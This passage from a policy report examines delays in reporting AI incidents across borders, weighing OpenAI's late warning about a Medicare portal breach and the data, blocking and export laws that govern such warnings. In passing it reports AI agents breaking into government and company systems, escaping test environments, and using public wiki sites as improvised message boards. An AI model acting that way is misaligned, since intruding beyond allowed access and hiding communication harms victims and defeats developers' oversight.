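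Gomez and colleagues propose a detection asymmetry, in which only the developer can see the early stage of an incident. This case qualifies that idea, because both the developer and the victim could in principle have seen the early stage, but neither was looking. A faster route for warnings would not have saved any of these 54 days.

### Why OpenAI took another 29 days to write

OpenAI has said that it wanted to finish its investigation before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a post on the AI incident blog Bot Mutiny. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, went further when he apologized to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, saying OpenAI had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information" (Pearlman, 2026,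 *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

OpenAI's long wait before sending a warning seems to have achieved very little. There is a reasonable case for investigating first, because an early notice can be wrong and people soon stop reading notices from a company that sends repeated false alarms, but a few days of checking would have dealt with most of that risk. In its eventual five-paragraph email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Less than three weeks later, it said publicly that the model had retrieved credentials. The warning was therefore late and also wrong on a point that matters in practice, because an agency needs to replace credentials that an outsider has seen.

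The delay also left the website open to other intruders, because the flaw that OpenAI's agent had used to get in was still there. OpenAI knew about the flaw by 12 August, and Services Australia was working on a fix on 14 September. For those 33 days, anyone else who found the flaw could have used it, and the only organization known to be aware of it was overseas, preparing a fuller report. There is no sign that anyone else did use it.

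The email was useful mainly as an alert that named the website with the flaw and described roughly what the model had been able to do there. OpenAI could probably have sent that much in mid-August.

### Why Canberra took nine more

The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, at an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. The agency's cybersecurity team found it about 35 hours later, at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, during a "daily sweep" of the inbox, according to the tabled documents. Staff began to check the claim after the weekend, on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed the flaw, and the agency informed the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for the country's cyber defence.

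The news took roughly four more days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites the Guardian. That was 12 days after OpenAI offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

The wording of the email may have contributed to the delay. OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability", the kind of tip the inbox exists to receive, so the staff who opened it sensibly set about testing whether the flaw was real. But OpenAI was also admitting that its AI had broken into a foreign government's system, and the email would probably have moved up the hierarchy faster if it had opened with that fact.

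Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public in New York on 24 September. He said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government and that the manner of the notification was unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long' for OpenAI*). Both complaints are fair. Documents that his government tabled two months later show that its own agencies took nine days to pass the message to his office. That delay was much shorter than OpenAI's. If the email had gone straight to the prime minister's office, he would have known on day 83 instead of day 92.

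Not knowing whom to contact is a poor explanation for OpenAI's 29-day delay, since the company could have started writing the warning without an address. It might explain why OpenAI used a public mailbox, but not very well. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and has said that Altman did not mention the matter. Altman may not have known about it himself, but a company whose chief executive can get a meeting with a head of government could surely have found a better contact.

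### Whether a law or a secrecy claim played any part

OpenAI held the records of what its own model had done. The warning contained no patient data and went to the owner of the affected website, in a country friendly to the United States. Few cross-border warnings are likely to be easier to send, and a localization law would have restricted very little of this one.

OpenAI's behaviour is also some indirect evidence that no legal obstacle delayed its warning. The company was facing a hostile inquiry and a great deal of bad press, and the need for legal clearance would have been a more flattering explanation than the one it gave. Instead, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) opens with an admission that the company should have handled its response better, and Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties of breaches immediately. The company could hardly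 promise this if it thought the law prevented it. Dave Orr, head of safeguards at Anthropic, told the same inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". This was easy to say because Anthropic had found no such breach in Australia, but Orr evidently did not expect a legal problem either.

Even so, lawyers may well have taken up some of the 29 days for a different reason, which is that admitting to a break-in is risky. After OpenAI's notice, Albanese asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. A government review later set out options for a new offence of "failure to prevent" such incidents. These responses act as a penalty for reporting, which helps to explain why some people propose legal protection for companies that report quickly. In this case, though, much of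 the anger was about how late the report came, so a company would be wrong to conclude that it should keep quiet.

Something closer to a secrecy claim appeared on the Australian side, but only after the warning had arrived. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. The prime minister's office knew by about 19 September and the public heard on 24 September, so a wish to control the timing could have delayed the public announcement by five days at most, and it did not delay the repair of the website. The government has also withheld the report containing its review's findings, although it published and accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

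The third recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", rather than require it, although the government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI had no clear AI-specific reporting deadline. A 72-hour deadline, like the one New York will apply from 2027, would have made the email due by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent it. But such a deadline helps only if the law counts the event as an incident, and New York's law probably would not have counted this one. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that New York and Illinois use essentially the same narrow definition as California, and that no case of an AI agent breaking out of a test has clearly met it so far.

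### Hugging Face and the EU's inquiry

The July incident at Hugging Face went differently. OpenAI's agents escaped from the closed environments where OpenAI was testing them and hacked the platform. OpenAI published a technical report, let outsiders investigate, and reported the incident to the EU's AI Office.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and had opened an investigation by mid-October. Fischer and Presta do not give the date of OpenAI's report or say what was missing from it, so this case can't be broken down into days as the Medicare case can. They describe a dispute over the report's content. The alert itself reached the EU, and the disagreement is presumably about the technical detail or the underlying records.

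OpenAI may not have had to report the hack, which arguably caused none of the harms that the AI Act lists as serious incidents. The Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidance, but the guidance is not binding. OpenAI reported anyway, perhaps because it wanted to be on good terms with a new regulator or because its lawyers read the Act broadly.

The narrow definition therefore did not stop the first report, but it could still delay further details. A company that can argue it never owed a report can also argue that the report it gave was complete enough, and the two sides may dispute this for months while other potential victims wait. The inquiry could settle the question for future incidents.

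A secrecy claim might explain the gaps in the disclosure, since a company might hold back trade secrets or details that would help someone repeat the attack. OpenAI published a technical report and admitted outside investigators, which makes a general policy of secrecy unlikely, but it could still have withheld the part that the AI Office wanted. Localization law is a less likely explanation, because an American company was describing the behaviour of its own agents at what Pearlman calls a US firm. For the same reason, the hack may not have crossed a border, and the case is included here because of the report to Brussels.

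### Gemini and the three companies

Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

That delay measures the time until Google told the *public*, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 29 days. Google or the laboratory may have told the three companies privately on the first day, in which case the notification delay was close to zero and the complaint is only about transparency. Otherwise, the companies went without a warning for about as long as the public did. Fischer and Presta don't say which happened or where the three companies are based, so it isn't certain that any warning had to cross a border.

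The simplest explanation for the public delay is that Google had no duty to publish and saw no advantage in doing so. No US federal law clearly required a report. Google was able to comment once a journalist asked, which suggests that it could have spoken earlier and chose not to. If a localization law had prevented it from commenting, that law would still have applied after the journalist asked. A contract might be a likelier cause than a localization law, since agreements between developers and outside testers often contain confidentiality clauses, but nothing in Fischer and Presta's account points to one.

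Public disclosure matters even if the victims already know, because other developers may use the same laboratory or a similar test setup, and they can't check for a fault they haven't heard of.

OpenAI did something similar on 5 September, when it acknowledged that its agents had been using wiki sites, which anyone can edit, as improvised message boards. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) notes that the statement followed the agency's own report about a German site that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over earlier in the year. In both cases the press, an unofficial source, prompted the company's public statement.

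### A warning that OpenAI decided not to send

None of these warnings needed to contain much personal data. But a warning about a dangerous user must identify the person to be useful, so privacy and localization laws ought to cause more trouble there. For example, OpenAI's systems had flagged the perpetrator of the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, before the attack.

OpenAI flagged and banned the future attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months before the shooting, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the attacker killed two family members and then, at the school, five students and an educational assistant, according to Fortune (2026). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town for the company's failure to alert the police.

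The attacker also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the attacker's name became public. OpenAI told a Canadian minister in a letter that it had shared this account with law enforcement upon discovering it. This is the closest the 2026 record comes to testing whether misuse information can cross a border quickly, and it apparently could. But eight people were dead and the police were investigating, so the legal grounds for sharing were as strong as they ever get. Sending the police the name of someone who has only written violent messages is a harder decision, legally and ethically, and privacy may have weighed on OpenAI's choice in 2025. The Next Web (2026) reported in April, however, that the company had since voluntarily lowered its threshold for reporting and set up a contact with Canada's federal police. Canada had no law at that time requiring AI companies to report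 threats. Since OpenAI could change its practice without a change in the law, its own policy was probably the main obstacle.

### Which cases are missing

All the developers in these cases are American. The warnings they owed went to other American companies, to allied governments or to the EU, and most of them needed no restricted data. If localization laws slow incident reports, it will be in other cases, such as when a company in China has to decide whether it may send logs to a foreign government, or when a bank has to keep its records of an attack inside the country. The American cases contain almost no information about such situations.

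The sample is also skewed because it includes only cases that a company or government disclosed or a journalist uncovered. It may miss cases in which a law stopped a warning altogether, since these might leave no record, whereas a delayed warning would leave a dated email. It also leaves out incidents that nobody has detected. There may be a fair number of these, as OpenAI is still going through its agents' tests back to November 2025.

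The intrusions were also accidents during training and testing, and as far as anyone knows they did limited harm. A company embarrassed by a runaway test can apologize and move on. When a state's own hackers are behind an incident, or the victim is a military network, the people who know about it are more likely to be intelligence officers, and a claim of secrecy is much more likely.

Even in the Medicare case, the evidence is uneven. The tabled messages show what happened on the Australian side almost hour by hour. The 29 days inside OpenAI matter most for the notification delay, but the public has only the company's own summary of them. An internal log of who reviewed the draft notice, and when, would show whether lawyers held it up and why.

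## Which laws can stop an incident report at a border?

Very few laws can stop a bare alert from leaving a country. A Chinese blocking rule might stop one addressed to a foreign police force or court, and secrecy law might apply once a government has taken over the case. Laws restrict the underlying records much more tightly, although most permit transfers in an emergency, at least on paper. The main exception is China's ban on giving data to foreign police without approval, which has no emergency clause and no deadline for deciding whether to approve a request.

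These laws rarely stop a report physically. Gu Zhaoqin, a partner at the Chinese law firm Duan & Duan, points out in Yicai Global's *Compliance, Not Tech, Is First Hurdle for Chinese AI Firms Going Global* that data doesn't pass through a customs checkpoint as goods do. An engineer in Hangzhou or Dublin can email a warning to anyone, but the company's lawyers may hold it back while they judge whether sending it could lead to a fine or a prosecution. An unclear law can therefore delay a report longer than a clear one, because the lawyers need more time to decide.

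### Storage mandates

A rule that only requires a company to keep data in the country should almost never hold up a warning. In 2022, for example, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, ordered companies to keep their system logs for 180 days "within the Indian jurisdiction". It soon explained that they could also keep copies abroad, as long as they could produce the logs when the agency asked.

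Suppose an AI agent breaks into a retailer in Mumbai and the logs show that it is about to try the same thing in Jakarta. The retailer's staff can read the logs in Mumbai and email a three-sentence summary of what they found to Jakarta without moving the logs. Under CERT-In's reading, the retailer could also send a copy of the logs unless another law prevented it.

India's central bank has a stricter rule for payment data, which companies must store only in India. They may process a payment abroad but must delete the foreign copy within about a day. A foreign regulator can see the data only with the central bank's approval. An Indian bank could still warn a foreign bank about an AI-assisted fraud, because a description of the method is not payment data. Foreign investigators who want to trace the money through individual transactions would have to wait for that approval.

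China's Cybersecurity Law, as amended in October 2025 and translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), requires operators of critical infrastructure to keep personal information and "important data" on the mainland. They need a government security assessment before sending either abroad. The storage requirement adds no delay during an incident, but the assessment can.

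Storage mandates could somewhat delay the earlier step of detecting an incident. Many international companies have one security team that monitors systems in every country. The Chinese authorities treat remote access from abroad as a transfer, so an analyst in Singapore who opens a log in Shanghai may need the same clearance as someone who downloads it. A company might set up a separate Chinese team in response, and then neither team would see a pattern that spans both sets of logs.

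### Transfer approvals

China's security assessment is slow enough to make a warning useless. The company sends the provincial office of the CAC, China's internet regulator, an application that includes its own risk assessment and a draft of its agreement with the foreign recipient. The office has 5 working days to check that the application is complete. CAC headquarters then has 7 to accept it and another 45 to decide. The total is 57 working days, or about 80 calendar days, and the CAC can extend the last stage in complicated cases. By comparison, OpenAI held back its Medicare warning for 29 days.

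Most incident reports would not need this assessment. Under rules that the CAC relaxed in March 2024, it applies to:

- personal information or important data from an operator of critical infrastructure
- important data from any other company
- personal information about more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal information about more than 10,000

Sending sensitive information about even one person out of China, such as a suspect's medical or financial details, normally requires either a certification or a standard contract with the recipient. A foreign ministry is unlikely to sign such a contract during a crisis.

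The 2024 rules also contain an emergency exemption. A company can skip the assessment, the contract and the certification if it must send personal information abroad in an emergency to protect people's lives, health or property. The company itself decides whether a transfer qualifies, and the people protected need not be Chinese.

The exemption does not cover important data, a vague category that includes data whose leak could endanger national security or public health. That would be a serious gap for AI incidents, but the same rules let a company assume its data is not "important" unless a regulator has told the company or announced publicly that it is. The law also has a stricter category, "core national data", which companies would have much less freedom to handle.

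A company can obtain some approvals before an incident, since a favourable assessment is valid for three years. For example, a Chinese developer could get approval to transfer security logs to its own office in Singapore, then use that approval when an incident happens. It could not do this for every foreign ministry that might need a warning, because the application has to name the recipient.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) usually lets a company decide whether to send personal data abroad. The company can send the data freely to countries whose data protection the European Commission has found adequate, such as Britain and Japan. For other countries, it normally uses the Commission's standard contract clauses. Article 49 lists exceptions for when neither route is available, and two of them look relevant to a dangerous incident.

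One of the GDPR's exceptions allows a transfer that is "necessary for important reasons of public interest". EU or national law must recognize the interest. A biological attack or the sabotage of a power grid should easily meet this requirement, since EU law already covers terrorism and cross-border threats to health. The GDPR's preamble gives contact tracing for contagious diseases as an example. The company doesn't need official approval before the transfer, but it must send only what the recipient needs. European regulators also insist that companies read the exceptions narrowly and not use them for routine transfers.

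The other exception protects the "vital interests" of any person, but it applies only where the person whose data the company sends is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent". That fits an unconscious victim but fits a suspect badly, since the suspect is able to consent and would refuse. A European developer that wants to name a suspect should therefore rely on public interest. Its lawyers should know this in advance, because fines under the GDPR can reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover.

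Russia has an approval step with a better-drafted emergency exception. A company must notify the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, before it starts sending personal data abroad. If the destination is not on Russia's list of countries with adequate protection, the company must wait while the regulator reviews the notice, which normally takes up to 10 working days. It can skip the wait if the transfer is necessary to protect the life or health of the person concerned "or other persons". The exception does not require consent, so it could cover data about a suspect.

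Under Vietnam's personal data law, in force since January 2026, a company can send data abroad immediately but must file an impact assessment with the Ministry of Public Security within 60 days of the first transfer. This requirement might deter some companies. Gu told Yicai Global that Southeast Asian countries are tightening their localization requirements, so other countries in the region may choose a stricter model.

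### Blocking rules

China's blocking rules are the strictest of these laws. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids companies and people in China to give foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies any data "stored within the mainland territory of the PRC" unless the "competent authorities" approve (DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China*, 2021). The article includes no time frame for approval and no exception for emergencies.

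Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same rule to personal information, according to the text in Prighter's *Rules for Cross-border Provision of Personal Information*. Article 13 of that law allows companies to handle personal information without consent when they need to protect lives or respond to a public health emergency, but this exception does not necessarily lift the ban in Article 41.

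Article 13 of China's Personal Information Protection Law probably does not remove the Article 41 requirement to get approval before giving data to foreign courts or police. American courts have relied on Article 13 to order companies to hand over data from China. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Applying China's Personal Information Protection Law to U.S. Discovery Requests* argues that they misread the law, because Article 13 removes only the need for consent. This is the more natural reading of the text. The 2024 exemption from CAC assessments also waives only the transfer procedures and does not mention approval under Article 41. A Chinese developer could therefore be allowed to send a suspect's name abroad in an emergency but still need approval to send it to foreign police.

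It is less clear whether Article 36 covers an unsolicited warning. Its first sentence concerns foreign *requests* for data, which suggests that the ban does too. But the ban itself doesn't mention requests, and a cautious lawyer would assume that it covers volunteered data. The law defines data as "any information record in electronic or other form", so even a two-line email to a foreign detective might count if it repeats something from a log in China. A spoken warning might fall outside the definition, though it would be strange for the law to allow a warning by phone but ban the same warning in writing.

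It is also hard to know which foreign bodies count as judicial or law enforcement bodies. Courts plainly count. A health ministry or a water utility is not a law enforcement body in the ordinary sense, but an office that both collects incident reports and imposes fines, such as the EU's AI Office, could be treated as one. In *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021), Jones Day expected the government to issue more detailed guidance to help companies work out when they needed approval. The law does not name the competent authority. In practice, it depends on the type of case, with the Ministry of Justice handling foreign civil lawsuits and several bodies sharing responsibility for criminal matters.

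The authorities can fine a company that breaks this rule up to 1 million yuan (about $150,000), or up to 5 million ($735,000) if the consequences are serious. They can also suspend its business or revoke its licence, and fine the responsible managers up to 500,000 yuan each. A large developer could easily afford the corporate fine, but losing its licence would be more serious.

China also has other laws against foreign demands. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) lists Article 36 as a blocking statute alongside the commerce ministry's rules against what it considers the unjustified use of foreign laws outside their own territory. In August 2026 the Ministry of Justice used a newer regulation of this kind against the EU. It found that the EU's cross-border investigation of Chinese entities in a subsidy case about the online retailer JD.com was an improper exercise of jurisdiction,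 according to a weekly bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce promotion centre (2026). The case involved neither AI nor an emergency, but it suggests that Beijing would object if the AI Office tried to compel a developer in China to hand over records after an incident. This gives the EU a reason to ask for voluntary disclosure first.

Article 48 of the GDPR looks similar but is much weaker. A foreign court judgment or official order to hand over personal data can only be "recognised or enforceable in any manner" if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The article does not forbid the transfer itself. If Peruvian police order a company in Dublin to disclose a suspect's account, the order has no force of its own in Ireland, but the company may still choose to send the data under the public-interest exception. The EU's Data Act also requires cloud providers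 to resist unlawful foreign government access to *non-personal* data in the EU. That rule might affect a cloud provider that holds a developer's logs, but it is aimed at foreign governments' demands, not at warnings the developer volunteers.

The United States has a blocking rule too, although people seldom call it one. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids companies that carry or store communications for the public from disclosing the contents. One exception lets a company disclose them immediately to a "governmental entity" when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. But the Act defines a governmental entity as "a department or agency of the United States or any State" or local government, so the exception does not cover disclosure to a foreign police force.

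On that definition, an American company could give a threatening conversation to the FBI within minutes, and the FBI could then pass it on, but the company could not rely on the same exception to send it to police in Lima. Countries with a data-access agreement under the CLOUD Act, such as Britain and Australia, can order the company directly to produce the conversation. Other countries have to make a formal request under a legal assistance treaty, and a review group appointed by President Barack Obama found in 2013 that this took about ten months on average.

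The Act restricts giving a suspect's name to the FBI more than sending it abroad, because account details are not "contents" and the restrictions on disclosing them apply only to American governmental entities. It is also uncertain whether the Act covers chatbots. Congress wrote it with email and remote computing in mind, and a conversation between a person and a model is not clearly a communication in that sense. A careful company would probably call the FBI before trying to settle that question.

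### State secrets and classification

A company's logs are not usually state secrets at first, but they can become secret when officials take an interest in them. China's state secrets law, revised in 2024, covers secret matters in criminal investigations, national security work, and science and technology. If a developer reports a planned attack to the police, and the police classify their investigation, the developer needs official approval to share that material abroad. Breaking the secrecy law, unlike breaking the data laws, can lead to prison. A company that consults its own government first may therefore lose the freedom to warn anyone else.

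The executive order on classification lets American officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a private developer's logs stay unclassified while they are only the developer's. Information that an intelligence agency adds can be classified. If a developer reports a suspicious account and an agency connects it to a foreign spy service, the developer could still warn the victims about the account, but the link to the spy service would probably be classified.

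The same order has an emergency exception that lets the head of an agency, or someone the head appoints, disclose classified information to people without clearance when it is necessary to respond to "an imminent threat to life" or to defend the country. This can happen within an hour if the right official is available. But the exception doesn't require disclosure, so an official worried about exposing a source can still decide against it. Information from an ally takes longer to share, because the United States would normally ask the ally before passing it to a third country.

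### Bulk data and export controls

The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, in force since April 2025, seems as if it could stop many warnings to China. It restricts Americans from giving "countries of concern" (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela) access to large quantities of sensitive data. The thresholds range from 100 people for human genomes to 10,000 for health or financial records and 100,000 for some combinations of ordinary identifiers.

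Ordinary incident reports fall outside the rule because they rarely contain data about so many people, and because the rule covers only data brokerage (selling or licensing data, and similar commercial deals) and vendor, employment and investment agreements. A developer that emails a warning to a Chinese hospital for free is not obviously doing any of these. The rule also exempts the US government's official business and some international work on influenza. A company that still has doubts can apply for a licence, and the department aims to decide within 45 days.

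The rule could complicate the response to a very large incident. If an AI agent steals the health records of 50,000 Americans and the developer hires a firm in Shanghai to help trace them, the contract is a vendor agreement and the files exceed the threshold. The developer would have to meet federal security requirements or find a firm elsewhere. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison, so many lawyers will advise caution even where the rule probably does not apply.

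Export controls cover know-how as well as goods, so they can apply to the technical detail in an incident report. For example, the US Commerce Department controls unpublished technology for producing certain pathogens. Sending it abroad can require a licence, and agencies have up to 90 days to decide or refer a dispute to the president. EU countries enforce a common list of "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses, but each country sets its own processing times. Both systems exempt published information, but that exemption is little help when the facts are dangerous, because using it would mean publishing them.

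On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its own list of banned and restricted exports, in the commerce ministry's official notice *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (MOFCOM, 2026). These technologies concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The draft also covers biomedicine and solar power. The consultation closed on 15 November, and the final list had not appeared by early December.

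Under the draft, companies could not export banned technologies and would need a licence to export restricted ones. According to the ministry's answers to reporters (2026), the draft would ban 14 of the 40 technologies it covers, including AI that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict the other 26, including AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities. China has separate rules on reporting vulnerabilities. The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

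The malicious-code entry is the most relevant to incident reports. Suppose someone abroad uses a Chinese model to write malware that keeps changing to avoid detection. Foreign defenders want samples and may also want to know how the model produces new versions. The ministry's answers say that products made with the listed technologies are outside the controls, so the developer could presumably send the samples. The controls might still cover an explanation of the method, because it could amount to describing the banned technology.

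Even so, a warning may not count as an export. China's regulation on technology exports covers transfers made through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation, and a free warning to a victim is hard to fit into any of these. The current interim rule supports this reading. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register before exporting a listed technology. The situations MOFCOM names are a sale or other transfer of ownership abroad, a licence for foreign use, and a change to a foreign owner. MOFCOM can add others, but the notice doesn't mention incident warnings.

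Registration is also fairly quick. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that a social media account linked to state television announced on 22 October, six days after the rule began, that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. However, registration may take longer for companies that are less prominent or whose models the government is less eager to promote, and even six days would be too slow for an attack in progress.

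Using a Chinese model through a website or app would not count as an export, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign researcher could therefore reproduce a dangerous fault through the public service and publish the result from outside China. The export controls apply to installing a restricted model on servers abroad, so they might delay a developer that wants to give a foreign safety institute a copy to test.

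The ministry has announced an emergency procedure, but it is unclear whether it covers AI. Restricted technology that someone needs abroad for a public health emergency or humanitarian relief would qualify for an "automatic" licence, which the ministry, in its answer on AI, describes as allowing export almost as soon as the company files. However, the ministry mentioned public health emergencies only in its answer on biomedicine. AI technologies have their own list of cases for automatic licences, which includes open-source releases, joint research and work on international standards but not emergencies. The final text might extend the procedure to AI, but a Chinese company can't rely on that yet.

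### A planned attack in Lima

An invented case shows how these rules combine. A developer's safety team discovers that a user in Lima has spent three weeks using its model to prepare the release of a dangerous bacterium. Nobody else in Peru knows about the plan. The records are in the developer's home country, which has no special data agreement with Peru.

The alert contains a warning that somebody in Lima may be about to release a bacterium and a request that the authorities call the developer. The technical detail includes the name of the bacterium, equipment the suspect may have bought and the steps the model helped with. The underlying records contain the conversations and the suspect's name, payment details and internet addresses.

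The table shows the law as of early December 2026. For China, it also shows what would happen if the draft export list took effect unchanged.

| Part of the report | Law | What may go at once | What needs approval, and from whom | How long approval takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, without a name | China | The alert, if it goes to the health ministry | Possibly the same alert to the police, from the "competent authorities" | No limit stated |
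| | EU | The alert, to anyone | Nothing | No wait |
| | US | The alert, to anyone | Nothing | No wait |
| Technical detail | China | Published facts and signs to look for, to the health ministry | Restricted technology, from the commerce ministry; under the draft, nobody could approve banned pathogen technology | Almost none with an automatic licence, otherwise up to 45 working days |
| | EU | Published facts and signs to look for | Unpublished pathogen technology on the dual-use list, from the national export authority | Each member state decides |
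| | US | Published facts and signs to look for | Controlled pathogen technology, from the Commerce Department | Up to 90 days, or longer in a dispute |
| Underlying records | China | Personal information the health ministry urgently needs | Any records for the police, from the "competent authorities"; important data, from the CAC | No limit stated for the police; 57 working days or more for important data |
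| | EU | Records Peru needs to prevent the attack, under the public-interest exception | Nothing, if the exception applies | No wait |
| | US | Account details, to Peru; conversations, to the FBI | Conversations for Peru, through the FBI or a treaty request | No limit stated for the FBI; about 10 months by treaty |

In the EU and the United States, the developer can send a useful warning on Monday morning. The European developer can include the suspect's name and the important parts of the conversations, as long as it records why Peru needs them. The American developer can send the name directly and leave the conversations to the FBI. If it is confident that the 1986 Act doesn't cover chatbots, it can send the conversations too.

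The Chinese developer's position depends heavily on whom it contacts. The health ministry can receive the alert and, in an emergency, personal information about the suspect. But the ministry would surely call the police immediately, and the law leaves unclear whether the developer has then indirectly "provided" data to the police. A developer that expects this might leave the suspect's name out of its first message. Hospitals would still know what to prepare for, but the warning would be much less useful for finding the suspect.

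The answer could depend on where the servers are. Gu writes that Chinese AI companies serve foreign customers from servers in China, from servers abroad, or from a mixture of the two. Article 36 covers data "stored within the mainland". If the developer keeps Peruvian users' conversations only in São Paulo, staff there can probably give them to Lima's police without Chinese approval, though Brazilian privacy law would then apply. If engineers in Hangzhou have copied the conversations there to investigate them, Article 36 covers those copies. It is less certain that the originals in São Paulo remain outside Article 36, but nothing in its text suggests that copying them would bring them under it.

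The technical detail is easier to send than the table may suggest. Peruvian investigators need to know what to look for and how to treat the victims, not how to make the agent, and most of this is public knowledge about the bacterium. Reporting is harder if the model invented a new method, because defenders might have to understand the method to detect its product. China's draft would ban the export of certain pathogen technology outright, and the automatic licence for health emergencies applies only to *restricted* technology. On a literal reading, the licence would therefore not cover the most dangerous biological knowledge. The developer would have to argue that a warning isn't an export, or ask the government to deliver the information.

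In China, the most realistic way to report anything that might reach a foreign police force is probably to ask the government to pass it on. Chinese police could contact Peruvian police through Interpol the same day, and no company would have to interpret Article 36. But no published law requires the Chinese police to do this, and the developer couldn't check whether they had.

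## Have such laws slowed security warnings before?

No public case shows a law of this kind delaying a particular security warning, although such laws have probably discouraged a few. The closest precedent is the reporting of software vulnerabilities, flaws that let an attacker misuse a program. Researchers have warned foreign companies about these flaws for decades, and since 2021 China has had strict rules on whom researchers may tell.

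A vulnerability report resembles the technical detail in an AI incident report, but it rarely contains personal data. The Chinese rules are therefore good evidence of what happens when a state controls security information, but not of the effects of privacy and storage laws. The evidence on those laws comes from a separate, smaller body of research on cyber defence.

### China's 2021 vulnerability rules

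China published its vulnerability disclosure rules in July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September. A company that makes a "network product", which covers most hardware and software, must report any vulnerability in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker has had a reasonable chance to fix it, unless the ministry agrees. They also may not give undisclosed details to "overseas organizations or individuals other than network product providers", according to The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*.

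Suppose a researcher in Chengdu finds a flaw in a pump controller made in Germany. The researcher is allowed to tell the German manufacturer at once, but not the Polish and Brazilian utilities that use the controller. This restriction is usually harmless, since only the manufacturer can fix the flaw and many researchers would tell nobody else anyway. It matters if the manufacturer is slow or has gone out of business, or if attackers are already using the flaw, because utilities that knew about the flaw could disconnect the controller while they waited for a fix.

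The restriction could also affect an AI incident like the Medicare breach. If a Chinese developer's agent had broken in through a flaw in software that Services Australia had bought, the developer could have described the flaw to the software's maker but perhaps not to Services Australia. It could presumably have told Services Australia that an AI agent had been inside its website, since that is a fact about an incident, not a product.

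The two-day duty binds only the makers of products, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, according to *US-China Tech*, a note by the law firm Linklaters. The rules only encourage other companies that run networks to tell the maker about a flaw. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, read the duty more broadly, as covering flaws in products that a company merely uses. The rules don't specify how serious a flaw must be before a company has to report it.

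China's rules don't require anyone to wait for the ministry before telling the maker about a flaw. A company that finds a flaw in another supplier's component must notify that supplier immediately, a faster warning than most countries require.

Critics object mainly to what the state might do with the reports. Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry passes them to the police ministry and the national cyber emergency centre, whose partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. Those partners could exploit a flaw before the maker has fixed it. Katie Moussouris, who helped pioneer payments for vulnerability reports, told The Record that the biggest problem would come if other countries copied the rule, because each government would then hold a store of unfixed flaws that others could steal.

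### The Log4j case

The best-known test of the rules came less than three months after they took effect, when Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, discovered a flaw in Log4j. Thousands of software packages use this free program to record their own activity. The flaw let an attacker run code on other people's computers by getting Log4j to record a specially written message. In the game Minecraft, typing the message into the chat was enough. Chen reported the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, the non-profit that supports Log4j.

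Most of the dates below come from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an investigation for the US government.

| Date (2021) | Event | Days since the first warning |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November | Chen emails Apache a description and a working demonstration | 0 |
| 29 November | Apache begins to review a fix, in public | 5 |
| 6 December | Apache posts a draft version of the repaired program | 12 |
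| 9 December | A Chinese security company, BoundaryX, discusses the flaw on WeChat, and Chen alerts Apache | 15 |
| 10 December | Apache releases the fix | 16 |
| 13 December | Alibaba tells the ministry, according to the Chinese government | 19 |
| 22 December | Chinese media report that the ministry has suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud | 28 |

The Chinese rules did not visibly delay the warning to Apache. Chen sent everything Apache needed in a single email, although nobody has published the date Chen found the flaw. Other users then waited 16 days for a public warning because Apache was preparing the fix. BoundaryX may have learned of the flaw from Apache's draft, which anyone could read, but the Cyber Safety Review Board could not confirm this. Many of the defenders the Board interviewed first heard about the Log4j flaw on social media, especially Twitter.

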